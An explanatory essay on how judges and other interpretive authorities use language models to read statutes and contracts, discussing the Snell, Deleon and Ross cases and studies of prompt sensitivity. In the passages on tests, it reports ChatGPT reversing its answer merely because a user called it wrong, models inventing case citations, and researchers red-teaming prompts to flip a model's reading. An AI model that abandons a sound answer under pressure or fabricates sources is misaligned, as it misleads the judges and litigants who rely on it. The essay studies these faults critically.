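# Language models in courts, religious authorities and standards bodies: who decides what a text means

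## Institutions whose readings bind others, and what language models do in them

Readers disagree about what statutes, scripture and fire codes mean, so many societies give certain people interpretive authority, the recognised power to settle for others what a text means. Judges hold it over statutes and contracts, muftis and rabbis over religious law, church offices over doctrine, and the committees of standards bodies over technical rules for things like boilers and wiring.

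By 2023 some of these people had begun to use large language models. A language model (from here on, a model) is a system trained on large amounts of text to continue or answer text; ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on such models. Office-holders use them to find precedents, to ask what a word ordinarily means, to draft rulings and to answer the public. The models hold no office, so office-holders still formally decide what a text means. Whether they still decide in practice depends on how much of the reading they hand over to a model and what the model does with it.

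### Correct, persuasive and binding readings

In 1958 the legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart made up a rule forbidding vehicles in a public park. Frederick Schauer (2008) explains in *A Critical Guide to Vehicles in the Park* that Hart used it to show that a rule has a core of clear applications, such as an ordinary car, and a "penumbra" of doubtful ones. Lon Fuller replied with the counterexample of patriots who want to mount a working military truck on a pedestal in the park as a war memorial. The truck is plainly a vehicle in everyday talk, yet Fuller thought nobody could know whether the rule covered it without asking what the rule was for.

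In the version told by COHUBICOL, a research project on law and computing, a visitor with a scooter decides that the ban probably targets machines that endanger people on foot. The visitor rides in, and a police officer who reads the sign differently issues a fine. The visitor may well be right. Anybody can read a text correctly, but a correct reading doesn't by itself oblige anybody else to do anything.

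A law professor then publishes an article siding with the visitor. The professor's reading is persuasive if its reasons convince others, but anyone who finds them weak may ignore it. The visitor contests the fine, and a court rules that scooters are vehicles. That reading is binding, so the visitor must pay even if they disagree with it. Pomona College's course notes, *Hart on Judicial Interpretation*, make the same point with a rickshaw, which is definitively a vehicle in law only once the judge has decided that it is.

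A court's binding reading may be wrong. In *Brown v. Allen* (1953), Justice Robert Jackson wrote that the justices of the U.S. Supreme Court are "infallible only because we are final", and guessed that a still higher court would reverse a good share of their reversals. In borderline cases, there may have been no single correct reading before the court ruled. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precedent and Analogy in Legal Reasoning* calls a case legally indeterminate when the arguments on each side are equally good or nobody can rationally rank them. In such cases, there is no correct answer to check a judge's or a model's reading against.

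A binding reading has authority because of its source rather than its content. Schauer (2008), in *Authority and Authorities*, calls this content-independence and compares it to a parent who runs out of arguments and says "Because I said so". A lower court in New York must follow the state's highest court even if its judge thinks the higher court was wrong. Common-law systems (those of England, the United States and other countries that build law partly from past cases) apply this principle especially strongly, since later courts must generally follow even wrongly decided precedents until a court with the power to overrule them does so.

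Schauer's essay long predates language models, but its argument about "persuasive authority" bears directly on them. Lawyers use the term for sources, such as foreign judgments or treatises, that a court may follow but need not. Schauer thinks the term contradicts itself. A judge convinced by the reasons in a foreign judgment is learning from it, as she might learn from her brother-in-law; she treats it as an authority only when she follows it because of where it came from, whether or not its reasons convince her. Schauer prefers to call such sources optional, and suspects that courts mostly defer to them, since opinions so often appeal to what "most courts have held" without explaining why.

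A model's reading can be correct or persuasive, but no institution discussed here has made it binding. A judge can still use it in either of Schauer's two ways, by checking the reasons and finding them good or by accepting the answer because the model gave it. The published ruling might look the same in both cases.

### How four institutions reach a reading

In the United States, the party that loses a federal trial may normally appeal by filing a written brief arguing that the trial court made an error, according to the U.S. Courts' *Appeals* guide. The other side files a brief defending the result. Three judges decide, often after an oral argument in which each side gets about 15 minutes. Their decision is usually final, but the full court rehears some cases, and the loser can petition the Supreme Court, which typically takes a case only when it involves an unusually important legal principle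 or when appeals courts have interpreted the same law differently. The judges give their reasons in a written judgment. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a common-law judgment recites the facts, identifies the disputed question of law, reasons about it, rules on it and states who won. A later court bound by the ruling must either follow it or "distinguish" it by pointing to a difference in the facts that justifies a narrower rule.

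Germany's Federal Constitutional Court decides whether laws and official acts are compatible with the constitution. Anyone who claims that German public authority has violated their fundamental rights may complain to it, generally after exhausting every remedy in the ordinary courts, and it receives about 6,000 such complaints a year. One member, the reporting Justice, prepares a legal analysis and a draft decision, typically with help from clerks. Most cases end in a chamber of three Justices, who must be unanimous. The court's *Reaching a decision* notes that a chamber may turn a complaint away without giving reasons. If the three are not unanimous, a Senate of eight deliberates in private from the reporting Justice's draft, and dissenting Justices may attach a signed opinion. The court's rulings bind all courts and public authorities, and no other German court can overturn them. They generally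 bind only for the case in hand, but the court's *Effect of decisions* adds that some, especially on whether legislation is constitutional, have the force of law for everyone.

Religious authorities vary a great deal. A fatwa is an Islamic legal opinion that a qualified scholar, a mufti, gives in answer to a question. Dar al-Ifta's *What is fatwa?*, a guide from Egypt's state fatwa body, describes a first stage in which the mufti questions the inquirer until the problem is clear, taking into account time, place, people and prevailing conditions. The mufti then assigns the problem to its proper branch of jurisprudence in preparation for a ruling. Unlike court judgments, fatwas are generally not legally binding, but they carry religious authority, so they bind in the weaker sense that people are expected to follow them. A dissatisfied questioner usually has no appeal court but can ask another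 mufti. The reasons given in a fatwa range from almost none to pages of citation. Hierarchical churches are more like courts. For example, a litigant before a Catholic tribunal can appeal as far as Rome.

Standards bodies publish technical rules that become compulsory once a law or a contract adopts them. An engineer or inspector who is unsure what a clause requires can write to the body for a formal interpretation, which is its official answer. At ASME, the American engineering society behind a widely adopted boiler code, inquirers should phrase the question so that the committee can answer yes or no, and the published reply is often a single word. A person aggrieved by the answer may appeal to the committee.

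Gur-Arieh, Wang and Fazelpour (2026), in *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs*, see procedures like these as one of the main differences between an institution's reading and a model's. Institutions typically settle an unclear term by a recognisable route, with identifiable authors and traceable reasons, and people can contest the result. A model usually offers none of this. The paper uses "ambiguity collapse" for cases where a model gives one reading of a term that has several legitimate readings, without the usual human debate. The contrast somewhat overstates how well institutions give reasons, because a one-word reply from a committee explains no more than a chatbot does, and probably less. It is more accurate about authorship, because particular people sat on the committee and there is somewhere to send a complaint.

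### How a model produces an answer

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the tokens so far, it computes a probability for every possible next token, written P(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁). Training adjusts the model's internal numbers, often many billions of them, until these probabilities fit a large collection of text. To produce an answer, the software picks a token according to the probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats the calculation.

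Before instruction tuning, a language model may continue a question with more questions, because lists of questions are common in the text it learned from. Instruction tuning is further training that teaches the model to answer requests in ways its developers prefer, usually by giving it sample answers to imitate and by rewarding outputs that human or automated raters score highly. This complicates using a model as evidence of ordinary language. If a tuned model tends to call a scooter a vehicle, the reason could be how people write about scooters or what the raters preferred, and readers can't tell which from the answer alone.

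The prompt is the text a user gives a model. Suppose that, given a prompt about whether a scooter is a vehicle, the model assigns a probability of 0.7 to "yes" and 0.3 to "no". If ten people each ask once, about seven will get a yes and three a no, all worded with the same confidence. An operator can set the software to choose the most likely token every time, which removes most of this variation, but then all ten people get a yes and none of them learns that "no" had a probability of 0.3. Changing the wording of the prompt also changes the probabilities. "Is a scooter a vehicle?" and "Would a ban on vehicles in a park cover a child's scooter?" are different prompts, and a careful human might answer them differently too. Earlier turns in the conversation and hidden instructions from the operator also affect the probabilities, and companies replace their models often, so the same question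 six months later may go to a different system.

The same process produces invented sources. Legal writing is full of case citations, which have a rigid form of two names, a volume number, a reporter, a page and a year. A model that has learned this form can fill it with plausible names and numbers, and the step that picks the next token does not check whether the case exists. Many current systems search first and write from the results, which helps a lot, but a model can still cite a real case for something the court never held.

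The Council of Europe's European Commission for the Efficiency of Justice (CEPEJ) warns courts about AI translation on similar grounds. Its *2nd Report on the Use of Artificial Intelligence (AI) in the Judiciary* (2026) says that such tools predict words from probability and not from meaning or truth. That is a fair description of the mechanism, and it implies that fluent prose is poor evidence of accuracy. It doesn't imply that the output is usually wrong, because predicting text well requires learning a good deal about what the text concerns.

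### Five uses, from searching to deciding

Institutions use language models to search texts, summarise them, provide evidence of what they mean, draft rulings, and make decisions. Each use in this list hands more of the interpretation to the model than the one before it.

Using a language model for search hands over the least interpretation, because the model helps find texts and a person reads them. One example is the Ukrainian Supreme Court's database of its own legal positions, which CEPEJ lists as using elements of generative AI. Even so, a judge cannot weigh a precedent that never appeared in the results. EU legislators seem to have recognised this, since the AI Act's list of high-risk systems covers tools meant to help a judicial authority in "researching and interpreting facts and the law".

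Someone who reads a language model's summary may never open the original. Switzerland's Chat-TF, for instance, can be used to produce summaries: it removes the names from a query, sends it to an outside chatbot, and restores the names afterwards. Summarising a legal text often requires interpreting it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses a case in which a person fell ill from an opaque bottle of ginger beer with a decomposing snail inside, and the court held the manufacturer liable even though the two had no contract. The ruling could be read as covering beverages, things people consume, articles for human use, or anything that can injure if negligently made. Lawyers have to work out which from the whole judgment. A two-line summary has to use one of these descriptions, and the choice determines how far the precedent reaches.

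A language model serves as evidence of meaning when an interpreter asks it what a word means and counts the answer for or against a reading. The interpreter usually wants the ordinary meaning, which is what a competent ordinary reader would take the words of a legal text to mean. In the best-known example, the American judge Kevin Newsom asked chatbots in 2024 whether installing an in-ground trampoline is "landscaping". The model's answer bears directly on the question before the court, but the judge still weighs it against dictionaries, context and argument, and can reject it.

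Drafting goes further because a single draft covers which facts matter, which precedents govern and how the reasoning runs. CEPEJ describes a Bulgarian tool that generates draft judicial acts from mandatory case law and from further cases that appellate and cassation judges select. Judges have long worked from other people's drafts. The eight German Justices deliberate on a colleague's proposal, which clerks may have helped prepare, but the colleague is in the room and they can ask why a paragraph is there.

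A model decides when its output settles the matter. CEPEJ had received no reports of fully automated decisions without human supervision, but its register is mostly European, so this is weak evidence about the rest of the world. The nearest real example comes from outside the courts. Gur-Arieh and colleagues recount that in 2023 an Iowa school district used ChatGPT to screen library books under a law against depictions of "sex acts", to avoid reviewing each book by hand. Officials remained formally in charge, but if nobody opened a book, ChatGPT's interpretation of "sex acts" was the only one applied to it.

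That example also shows the weakness of any ranking of tasks by how much interpretation they leave to a model. The same task can leave very different amounts to the model, depending on how people use its output. A judge who rewrites a model's draft line by line keeps more of the interpretation than one who reads only a model's summaries and never doubts them.

### Which uses the public can see

When a judge uses a language model as evidence of what a text means, readers can see this if the judge chooses to write about it, as Newsom did. They can then rerun the question and argue with the answer. Chatbots that answer the public are visible by nature. Official court tools are partly visible through CEPEJ's public register, which listed 176 of them in 2026, not all of them AI. Of the 51 added during 2025, 33 offered decision support and 25 offered information and assistance, with many tools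 counted in two categories. The register lists each tool, who runs it and whom it serves, but a litigant can't learn from it whether anyone used the tool in her case. It also doesn't cover fatwa councils or standards committees.

Searching, summarising and drafting with language models mostly happen out of sight, as judges' reading, conferring and work with clerks always have. Some of this is what CEPEJ calls "shadow AI", the unauthorised use of commercial public AI tools within the judiciary, which no register will list. Outsiders tend to learn of hidden use when a ruling cites a case that does not exist, or from surveys, which depend on what judges are willing to report. CEPEJ also found that countries have no systematic way of collecting data on how these tools affect justice. It saw no evidence so far that they make decisions fairer or more accurate, although they reportedly make legal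 work faster.

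## A model's answer as evidence of ordinary meaning

When judges ask a language model what a word means and say so in a published opinion, they leave a record that anyone can examine. In the three best-known examples, all American cases from 2024 and 2025, judges quoted a chatbot as a kind of evidence. Two cases concerned the meaning of words in a legal text, and the third concerned what counts as common knowledge about dogs and hot cars.

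### What judges look for, and where they look

When a statute or contract leaves a word undefined, American courts usually start from its ordinary meaning. In *Nix v. Hedden* (1893), the Supreme Court treated tomatoes as vegetables under a tariff law because people commonly talk about them that way, even though botanists class them as fruit. But technical terms keep their technical sense, and words carry the meaning they had when the text was adopted, so a judge reading a statute from 1964 looks for how people used the word in 1964.

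Ordinary meaning matters most to textualists, who think judges should apply what a law's words would convey to an ordinary reader. *Large Language Models for Legal Interpretation?* (Waldon, Schneider and colleagues, 2025) describes all the current Supreme Court Justices as textualists of slightly different kinds when they interpret statutes. Most textualists regard ordinary meaning as at least partly a question of fact about how people use language, so they look for evidence beyond their own intuitions.

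Judges have traditionally used dictionaries as evidence of a word's ordinary meaning. Editors at Merriam-Webster read published material, mark interesting uses of words for a database of more than 70 million words, and write definitions from what they find. But an entry often lists several senses, and the judge has to choose. In 2022 a federal judge in Florida struck down a mask mandate on public transport after asking whether masks counted as "sanitation". *Against AI Jurisprudence* (Pruss and Allen, 2025) recounts that she found two senses in dictionaries, cleaning something and keeping it clean, and thought only the second could cover masks.

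To choose between them, she used corpus linguistics, searching a large collection of texts and counting how people use a word. She found that the cleaning sense was more common and struck down the mandate. Other researchers analyzed the same word and reached the opposite conclusion. Even if her count was right, the inference was weak, because the most common sense of a word isn't its only ordinary sense. For example, people write about banks that hold money far more often than river banks, but in a rule against fishing from the bank, "bank" means a river bank.

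Researchers can survey people about what a word covers. The legal scholar Kevin Tobia, for example, had about 2,800 English speakers judge whether buses, bicycles, ambulances and other things were vehicles. Surveys are probably the closest anyone gets to observing ordinary readers, but a judge can't realistically commission one for every disputed word.

### Three cases in which judges asked a chatbot

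James Snell, a landscaper in Alabama, sank a trampoline into a family's back yard. He dug a pit, drained it, lined it with concrete-block walls and added a decorative wooden cap. A girl later fell, allegedly hitting her face on the wood, and her father sued. Snell's insurance policy covered injuries arising from "landscaping" but didn't define the word, and the insurer refused to defend him. In *Snell v. United Specialty Insurance Company* (2024), the Eleventh Circuit, a federal appeals court, sided with the insurer without deciding what "landscaping" meant. It relied on Snell's insurance application, which Alabama law treats as part of the policy. He had ticked "No" when asked whether he built or installed recreational equipment.

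Judge Kevin Newsom joined that ruling and wrote a concurrence, a separate opinion, about the hours he had spent on "landscaping" before the panel decided the case on other grounds. The dictionaries left him unsure whether landscaping had to involve plants or be for looks rather than use. Photographs of the trampoline gave him a gut feeling that it wasn't landscaping, but he couldn't say why. So his clerk asked ChatGPT, "What is the ordinary meaning of 'landscaping'?" The answer covered changes to land "for aesthetic or practical purposes", including paths, fences and water features. They then asked, "Is installing an in-ground trampoline 'landscaping'?" The answer was that it could be. Newsom put the same two questions to Google's Bard, and he printed one answer to each question from each model.

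Newsom concluded from both models' answers that Snell's work "just might be landscaping". The appendix to his opinion gives weaker support for this, because Bard's answer added little to what he had already found in dictionaries. According to that answer, the trampoline counted as landscaping on a broad definition (any change to the visible features of land) but not on a narrow one (planting and looking after vegetation), and the choice between them was a matter of opinion.

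A little over three months later, in the Eleventh Circuit's *United States v. Deleon* (2024), he tried again with the phrase "physically restrained." Federal sentencing guidelines recommend a longer sentence if a robber "physically restrained" somebody. Joseph Deleon had robbed a convenience store by pointing a gun at the cashier across the counter. The robbery took about a minute, and nothing in the record suggests that Deleon touched the cashier. The panel upheld the increase because the court's earlier decisions required it, although all three judges thought those decisions were wrong.

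Dictionaries define "physically" and "restrained", but Newsom knew of none that defined "physically restrained". His colleague Robin Rosenbaum looked up each word and combined the definitions. Newsom asked ChatGPT about the whole phrase, then asked Claude twice. Claude's second answer was shorter and arranged differently, which unsettled him, so he asked the free versions of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini the question ten times each, in a new chat each time.

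The thirty answers varied in length and examples, but Newsom found that they shared a "common core" of restraint through bodily contact or an object such as handcuffs. His clerk also ran the question once through OpenAI's paid developer interface with the setting for random variation at zero, and that answer expressly excluded "verbal commands or psychological tactics". The answers favoured Deleon and matched what Rosenbaum had found in dictionaries, but they did not affect Deleon's sentence because precedent controlled the case.

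Newsom came to see the variation as a point in the models' favour. He argued that if you asked every American what "physically restrained" means, you would hear many wordings with a common core, and that this core is the ordinary meaning. But ten answers from ChatGPT don't come from ten separate speakers. They are random draws from one model's probabilities, and a software setting controls how much they vary. Their variation therefore measures how consistent that model's output is, rather than how much people disagree.

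A common core can also leave the hard question open. Rosenbaum counted at least five other federal appeals courts that require more than a pointed gun and a command before applying the increase, and four that apply it more broadly, as her own court does. Judges on both sides would presumably agree that handcuffs count. One of Claude's ten answers included blocking somebody's path, which is closer to the cases that divide them.

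The third case, the D.C. Court of Appeals' *Ross v. United States* (2025), was about common knowledge. Niya Ross left her dog in a parked car for about an hour and twenty minutes on a 98°F (37°C) day, with the windows open a few inches. A trial judge convicted her of animal cruelty. The appeals court reversed the conviction 2–1 because the prosecution had not proved how hot the car was or that the dog had shown symptoms of heat distress, and the majority refused to accept common knowledge in place of that evidence.

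Judge Joshua Deahl, dissenting, asked ChatGPT whether it was harmful to leave a dog in a car in those conditions. The answer was that it was very harmful. His three clerks each asked the same question and also got an unequivocal yes. He then asked about the facts of an older case, in which the court had overturned a conviction for leaving a German shepherd outside for five hours at 25 degrees (−4°C). This time the answer was that it depended on the dog's health, coat, shelter and other factors. Deahl thought the two answers matched his own common sense, and so supported affirming Ross's conviction while letting the older decision stand.

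In a footnote, Judge Vijay Shanker's majority opinion tested ChatGPT on the facts of a different precedent, in which the court had held that a jury couldn't infer that a ten-year-old Dodge Intrepid was worth at least $1,000. ChatGPT valued such a car at $3,000 to $5,000, so its answer was a poor guide to what the court would let a jury infer. Deahl responded by asking ChatGPT whether the car was worth more than $1,000 *beyond a reasonable doubt*. ChatGPT replied that it depended on condition, mileage and other factors. Both judges asked sensible questions about the same car, and each got an answer that supported his own position.

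Deahl admitted that ChatGPT is a bad proxy for common knowledge, since it could also name the forty-first element, niobium. He still gave its answer some weight because a claim has to be true before it can be common knowledge. The majority wrote that it shared his doubts. Lawfare describes the majority as explicitly rejecting ChatGPT as a reliable judge of common knowledge, which is a bit stronger than the footnote. Judge John Howard joined the majority and wrote separately, mainly about security. For example, a judge who uploads briefs to a commercial chatbot could leak who is on the panel before the court announces it. Howard approved of what both colleagues had done because neither had delegated the decision to the tool.

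A model trained on law reviews and trade manuals can reproduce senses of a word that ordinary readers have never met, and its answer may not distinguish these from the everyday senses.

No model's answer changed the result in any of the three cases. They remain the standard examples of the practice in the United States. An August article in the bar journal Colorado Lawyer (2026), for instance, used *Deleon* to explain it. Some courts elsewhere have gone further. Waldon and colleagues list judges in Colombia, India and Pakistan who have used chatbots to interpret law, and Lawfare reports that a court in China has built language models into its work.

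### The argument, premise by premise

The term "generative interpretation" comes from a 2024 article by the law professors Yonathan Arbel and David Hoffman, who used contract cases to argue that models are already good enough to help courts and litigants. *Generative Misinterpretation* (Grimmelmann, Sobel and Stein, 2026) uses the term to mean asking a model to resolve interpretive questions from actual cases, and distinguishes this from generative adjudication, where the model resolves the whole dispute. Adam Unikowsky, an appellate lawyer, has tried generative adjudication by giving Claude entire case files and asking it for judicial opinions.

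The argument for the modest version, where the model only supplies evidence about words, seems to need four premises:

1. The law asks how ordinary readers understand the words.
2. The text that models learn from records how ordinary people use those words.
3. A model reports that usage faithfully.
4. A judge can ask without steering the answer.

Newsom makes the usual textualist argument that courts should read statutes and contracts as ordinary people do, because people have to live under them and read them as they read anything else in everyday life. Pruss and Allen argue that deciding what a legal word covers is not simply a question of fact, because it always involves a judgment about what the law should do. Even if a model could predict ordinary people's answers very accurately, they object that crowdsourcing the meaning of a law would lack democratic legitimacy.

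Lon Fuller's military truck is a good test of this disagreement. Even if a perfect poll or model showed that the truck is a vehicle, people would still argue about whether the park's ban on vehicles applies to a war memorial. Some textualists would reply that the ban does cover the truck, and that the council should change the rule. That reply is respectable, and it shows that Pruss and Allen's objection is to textualism itself. The objection counts against dictionaries and surveys about as much as against models, so a judge who already decides cases with a dictionary can't consistently use this objection to reject ChatGPT.

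Proponents can point to the quantity of training text. Newsom cites an estimate that GPT-3.5 Turbo, an early ChatGPT model, learned from 400 to 500 billion words, several thousand times the size of Merriam-Webster's database. For "landscaping", that text would include business websites, do-it-yourself guides, news stories, advertisements and idle chat. He sees little reason to think the people who wrote it were trying to influence lawsuits.

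They may have had other motives, though, since a firm that sells patios has a good reason to call them landscaping. Newsom worries more that the models' training text underrepresents people in poorer and rural communities, who may write less online, and that models may miss regional senses of words. In parts of the United States, a "toboggan" is a knitted hat, but when he asked ChatGPT for the word's ordinary meaning, it gave only the sled. He replies that dictionary editors also work mostly from published writing, so dictionaries underrepresent the same people. That's fair, but a dictionary included the hat meaning when ChatGPT didn't.

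The linguists are more critical. Waldon and colleagues treat it as a myth that training data reflect naturalistic language use. Pruss and Allen summarise a reply to Newsom in which the corpus linguists Thomas Lee and Jesse Egbert argue that outsiders know too little about the data to tell whether they represent ordinary speech. Newsom concedes the lack of information and wants developers to disclose more. Until they do, it is reasonable to guess that models learn from mostly ordinary English, but a court cannot check whether that is true for the word it is interpreting.

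Faithful reporting is the premise I would expect most readers to grant too quickly, so it needs more care.

 

Models can clearly use words the way people do, and they need to even for everyday tasks such as writing emails. Newsom notes that they distinguish the bat that flies from the bat used in baseball, and a teacher who passed out homework from one who passed out on the floor. They also handle phrases such as "white noise", whose meaning nobody could work out by looking up each word.

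But a judge who asks for a word's ordinary meaning wants a description of usage, and describing usage is a different skill from using words correctly. Nearly every English speaker uses "the" correctly, but very few could define it. Waldon and colleagues also reject as myths the claims that developers optimise chatbots to make correct statements about ordinary language and that chatbots can produce accurate abstractions of their training data. A model asked for a definition will most likely produce something that resembles the definitions in its training data, whether or not these match how people talk.

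*Snell* may be an example of this. The words "visible features of an area of land" appear in ChatGPT's definition of landscaping, in Bard's, and in the Wikipedia definition that Snell's lawyers had quoted in their brief. Both models may have picked up the wording from Wikipedia or from one of the many sites that copy it. If so, their answers looked like independent agreement but repeated an encyclopedia entry Newsom had already read, rather than summarizing how millions of people use the word.

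Lee and Egbert point out that many of the human raters who help tune chatbots after their initial training are not native English speakers, which has unpredictable effects on how well the output represents ordinary speech. Invented facts seem a smaller worry. Newsom argues that they do the most damage when a question has one specific answer, such as a case citation, and less when someone wants the general sense of a word.

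Grimmelmann and colleagues call the underlying problem an epistemic gap, meaning that proponents have not shown that their methods measure what they are supposed to measure. They distinguish this from a reliability gap, which concerns whether the same procedure would give the same result if repeated. For example, a survey asking an enormous number of people who eat breakfast cereal how hot the surface of the sun is could be careful and repeatable, but it would only show what cereal eaters think.

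Some proponents try to get more reliable results by measuring how the model represents words instead of asking it questions. A language model represents each word as a vector, a long list of numbers, and words that people use in similar contexts get similar vectors. The usual measure of closeness for two vectors *a* and *b* is their cosine similarity, (*a* · *b*) / (‖*a*‖ ‖*b*‖), which is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. A researcher can compare the cosine similarity of "vehicle" and "bicycle" with that of "vehicle" and "stroller", and will get the same numbers every time if the model and method are fixed.

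It's less clear what the numbers have to do with law. "Hot" and "cold" tend to have similar vectors because they appear in similar sentences, but no court should treat them as near-synonyms. Tobia objects that context, not a similarity score, settles what a word means. Grimmelmann and colleagues accept that Arbel and Hoffman's measurements of a model's inner workings make the method more reliable, but see no argument that they track meaning.

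The most promising reply is to check models' answers against people's. Pruss and Allen report that prompting a model and comparing vectors have both produced results that correlate significantly with Tobia's survey about vehicles. If agreement like that held for many kinds of words, a judge could rely on a model without understanding it, much as people rely on thermometers. Researchers can test whether it does, but one word that most people already agree about is a weak test.

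The remaining premise is that judges can question models neutrally. Newsom accepts that a judge or lawyer might shop among models or reword a question until they get the answer they want. He replies that people can already shop among dictionaries, and thinks models are probably harder to manipulate as long as judges disclose what they did. He recommends trying several prompts and models and reporting the full range of results. In *Deleon* he followed much of this advice by printing all thirty answers, but he worded the question only one way.

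In the *Ross* exchange over the Dodge Intrepid, adding the words "beyond a reasonable doubt" was fair, yet it changed the answer from a confident estimate to a cautious one. This suggests that bad faith isn't the main danger. Waldon and colleagues call the general problem "prejudiced prompting". They found that very subtle changes of wording, which a judge might make unintentionally, could produce opposite results, which is why they count the neutrality of models as their fourth myth. Pruss and Allen similarly argue that using a model doesn't remove the judge's discretion, because somebody still has to decide what to ask and what to do with the answer.

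Newsom later thought that asking about the trampoline had probably been a mistake, and that judges should ask only for the general meaning of a word. A question that leaves out the facts is harder to word in one party's favour, but the answer is also less useful. ChatGPT's general definition of landscaping included "other elements" that improve an outdoor space, and the dispute was whether a trampoline is one of them. Questions that come closer to deciding the case are more useful, but their wording matters more.

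Disclosing the prompts helps less than it seems to, because readers can't see any that the judge tried and abandoned. Readers also can't always repeat the experiment. Google had already replaced Bard with Gemini when Newsom published his opinion in *Snell*, so one of the two models he had queried was already out of date.

### Old faults and new ones

Newsom's best argument is that critics hold models to a standard that dictionaries don't meet. He is right about much of this. Judges choose among definitions and rarely explain how, as the "sanitation" ruling illustrates. Few judges know how editors compiled a given dictionary, and Justice Antonin Scalia, the best-known textualist, co-wrote a warning that some are hastily and cheaply made. Dictionaries also under-represent people who publish little, and they are weak on borderline cases, which make up most litigation over words.

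Chatbots also have faults that dictionaries don't. A dictionary's editors wrote its entry before the dispute began, without knowing who would benefit. A judge may pick the most convenient of a dozen dictionaries but can't have another written for the case. A chatbot writes each answer after the judge has seen the briefs and perhaps formed a view, and the judge can request any number of answers. The losing side can open the same edition of Webster's and find the same words, but may get a different answer from the chatbot with the same prompt.

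Dictionary editors also keep the passages behind a definition, so in principle somebody could check them. Newsom notes that it is nearly impossible to work out which training data a model drew on for a given answer. The company that made the model could also be a party to the case. Newsom doubts that any company would corrupt its own product to win one lawsuit, which seems right, but he suggests consulting several companies' models as a precaution.

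Unlike a dictionary, ChatGPT also applied its definition to Snell's trampoline and gave reasons, in prose that could have come from a brief. Grimmelmann and colleagues think this fluency makes the practice dangerous. Courts have long treated a well-reasoned opinion as a sign that a judge did the reasoning, but a model can produce such an opinion without that work. They call the result "Potemkin interpretation", a facade with nothing behind it. That criticism is probably too strong for a question about one word, where a judge can compare the answer with other sources in a few minutes. It is more serious for Unikowsky's machine-written opinions, which are much harder to check.

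Together, these differences suggest that one chatbot answer should count for less than one dictionary entry. The case for consulting a model is strongest when no dictionary defines the phrase. *Deleon* involved such a phrase, and the models' answers matched the result that Rosenbaum reached using dictionaries. The match is reassuring about the models, but it also means that they added little.

Waldon and colleagues advise judges to stop asking chatbots directly what legal words mean and instead use them as debating partners, to find arguments about meaning that the judge and the lawyers have missed. This avoids many of the problems above, because a judge can assess an argument on its merits without trusting the model that produced it, and it doesn't matter much if a different prompt would have produced a different argument. Bard's answer about the trampoline was no help as a verdict, but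 it set out a broad and a narrow reading of "landscaping" and what followed from each, much as a judge might want a clerk to do.

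## Tests of whether model answers are stable and match human readings

A judge who wants a model's verdict on what a word means, and not just its arguments, needs reason to think the verdict matches what ordinary readers would say. Researchers have tested this by asking models the same questions in many wordings and comparing the answers with surveys of people. Their conclusions seem to conflict. *Prompting from the bench* (Purushothama, Min and colleagues, 2025) says the evidence so far "spectacularly fails to meet the burden of proof", while *The Ordinary Meaning Bot* (Kruse, 2026) argues that simulated surveys are a practical and accurate alternative to dictionaries. Both could be right about their own data, because they tested different properties.

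### Stability, agreement and spread

A model's answer is stable if it stays the same when somebody rewords the question without changing its meaning. Stability is worth little by itself, since a model that answers yes to every question is perfectly stable.

Case-by-case agreement means that the model gives a yes answer for the same things people do. A court needs this kind of agreement because it is deciding about one particular trampoline or robbery.

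Matching the spread is a looser property. It means the model's answers overall are distributed like people's answers. If people are nearly unanimous about some objects and split over others, the model's answers show the same mixture, though not necessarily for the same objects.

A model can match the spread perfectly and still be useless. Suppose a survey and a model give these (invented) results:

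| Object | People who call it a vehicle | Model's answers that call it a vehicle |
|---|---|---|
| Bus | 90% | 10% |
| Moped | 70% | 30% |
| Bicycle | 50% | 50% |
| Skateboard | 30% | 70% |
| Pogo stick | 10% | 90% |

Both columns contain the same five percentages, so a test that compares only the two sets of numbers finds no difference, even though a court relying on this model would conclude that a pogo stick is a vehicle and a bus isn't. The correlation compares the answers object by object, using each figure's difference from the average of 50. The people's differences are 40, 20, 0, −20 and −40, and the model's are −40, −20, 0, 20 and 40. The products of the pairs add up to −4,000, and the squared differences add up to 4,000 on each side. The correlation is therefore −4,000 / √(4,000 × 4,000) = −1, the lowest value possible.

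A real model is unlikely to be that far off. But suppose it gets the bus, the bicycle and the pogo stick right and only swaps the percentages for the moped and the skateboard. The two sets of percentages still contain the same numbers, and the correlation is 0.6, which looks respectable, yet the model is wrong about two of the three objects that people might go to court over.

A model can also fail in the opposite way. If it answers 60, 55, 50, 45 and 40 per cent, its answers have a correlation of 1 with those of the people in the table, but a judge who relied on its percentages would wrongly conclude that the public is deeply divided about buses.

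### What happens when the question changes

The simplest experiment is to repeat the same question. Waldon and colleagues describe how the linguists Lee and Egbert asked ChatGPT 100 times whether the trampoline from *Snell* was landscaping. It gave a plain yes 68 times. Another 18 answers were that it could be landscaping, though not in the traditional sense, and 14 were that it could be if some condition held. None was a flat no, so judges who each asked once would have got roughly the same answer, but about a third of them would have seen a qualification that the others didn't.

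Lee and Egbert then told ChatGPT that its answer was wrong, and it withdrew the answer. When they asked the original question again, it answered that landscaping typically does not include installing such a trampoline. A witness who changed an answer just because someone called it wrong would be less reliable, but as Waldon and colleagues admit, no judge would publish an exchange like this one.

Waldon and colleagues tried to show that neutral-looking prompts can do the same. They call this red-teaming, which means deliberately trying to make a system fail. They used Ministral 8B, a small model that the French company Mistral released in October 2024. They kept random variation low and fixed the random seed (the number that starts the random draws) so that anyone could reproduce the outputs. Given the prompts from *Snell* and *Deleon*, Ministral produced answers much like the ones Judge Newsom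 had received. When they added "If not, what would you call it?" to the trampoline question, the model answered that installing the trampoline is not typically considered landscaping.

This is worrying because a careful judge might well add that follow-up to be fair to both sides. The result for "physically restrained" is weaker. The researchers asked what "kinds of meanings" people associate with the phrase, and Ministral listed six, including a feeling of being held back emotionally or psychologically. They regard this as clearly contradicting its earlier answer, in which the phrase required physical force or means. But asking for several meanings encourages figurative ones, and the first meaning Ministral listed was still being held in place by a person or a device.

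Waldon and colleagues present this work as a proof of concept. They tested one small model on two phrases, reported a single output per prompt, and searched for wordings that would change the answer. Their results show that such wordings exist, but not how often a judge would happen to use one.

Jonathan Choi's *Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models Are Unreliable Judges* (2025) tests whether a model's reading of a contract dispute changes when the dispute is reworded. Choi took five disputes that Arbel and Hoffman had used to argue for generative interpretation and had Claude 3.5 write 2,000 paraphrases of each. He then measured how the relative probability of the two competing readings varied across the paraphrases. According to Purushothama and colleagues, he found that the results were considerably sensitive to wording across various models, training methods and ways of processing the output.

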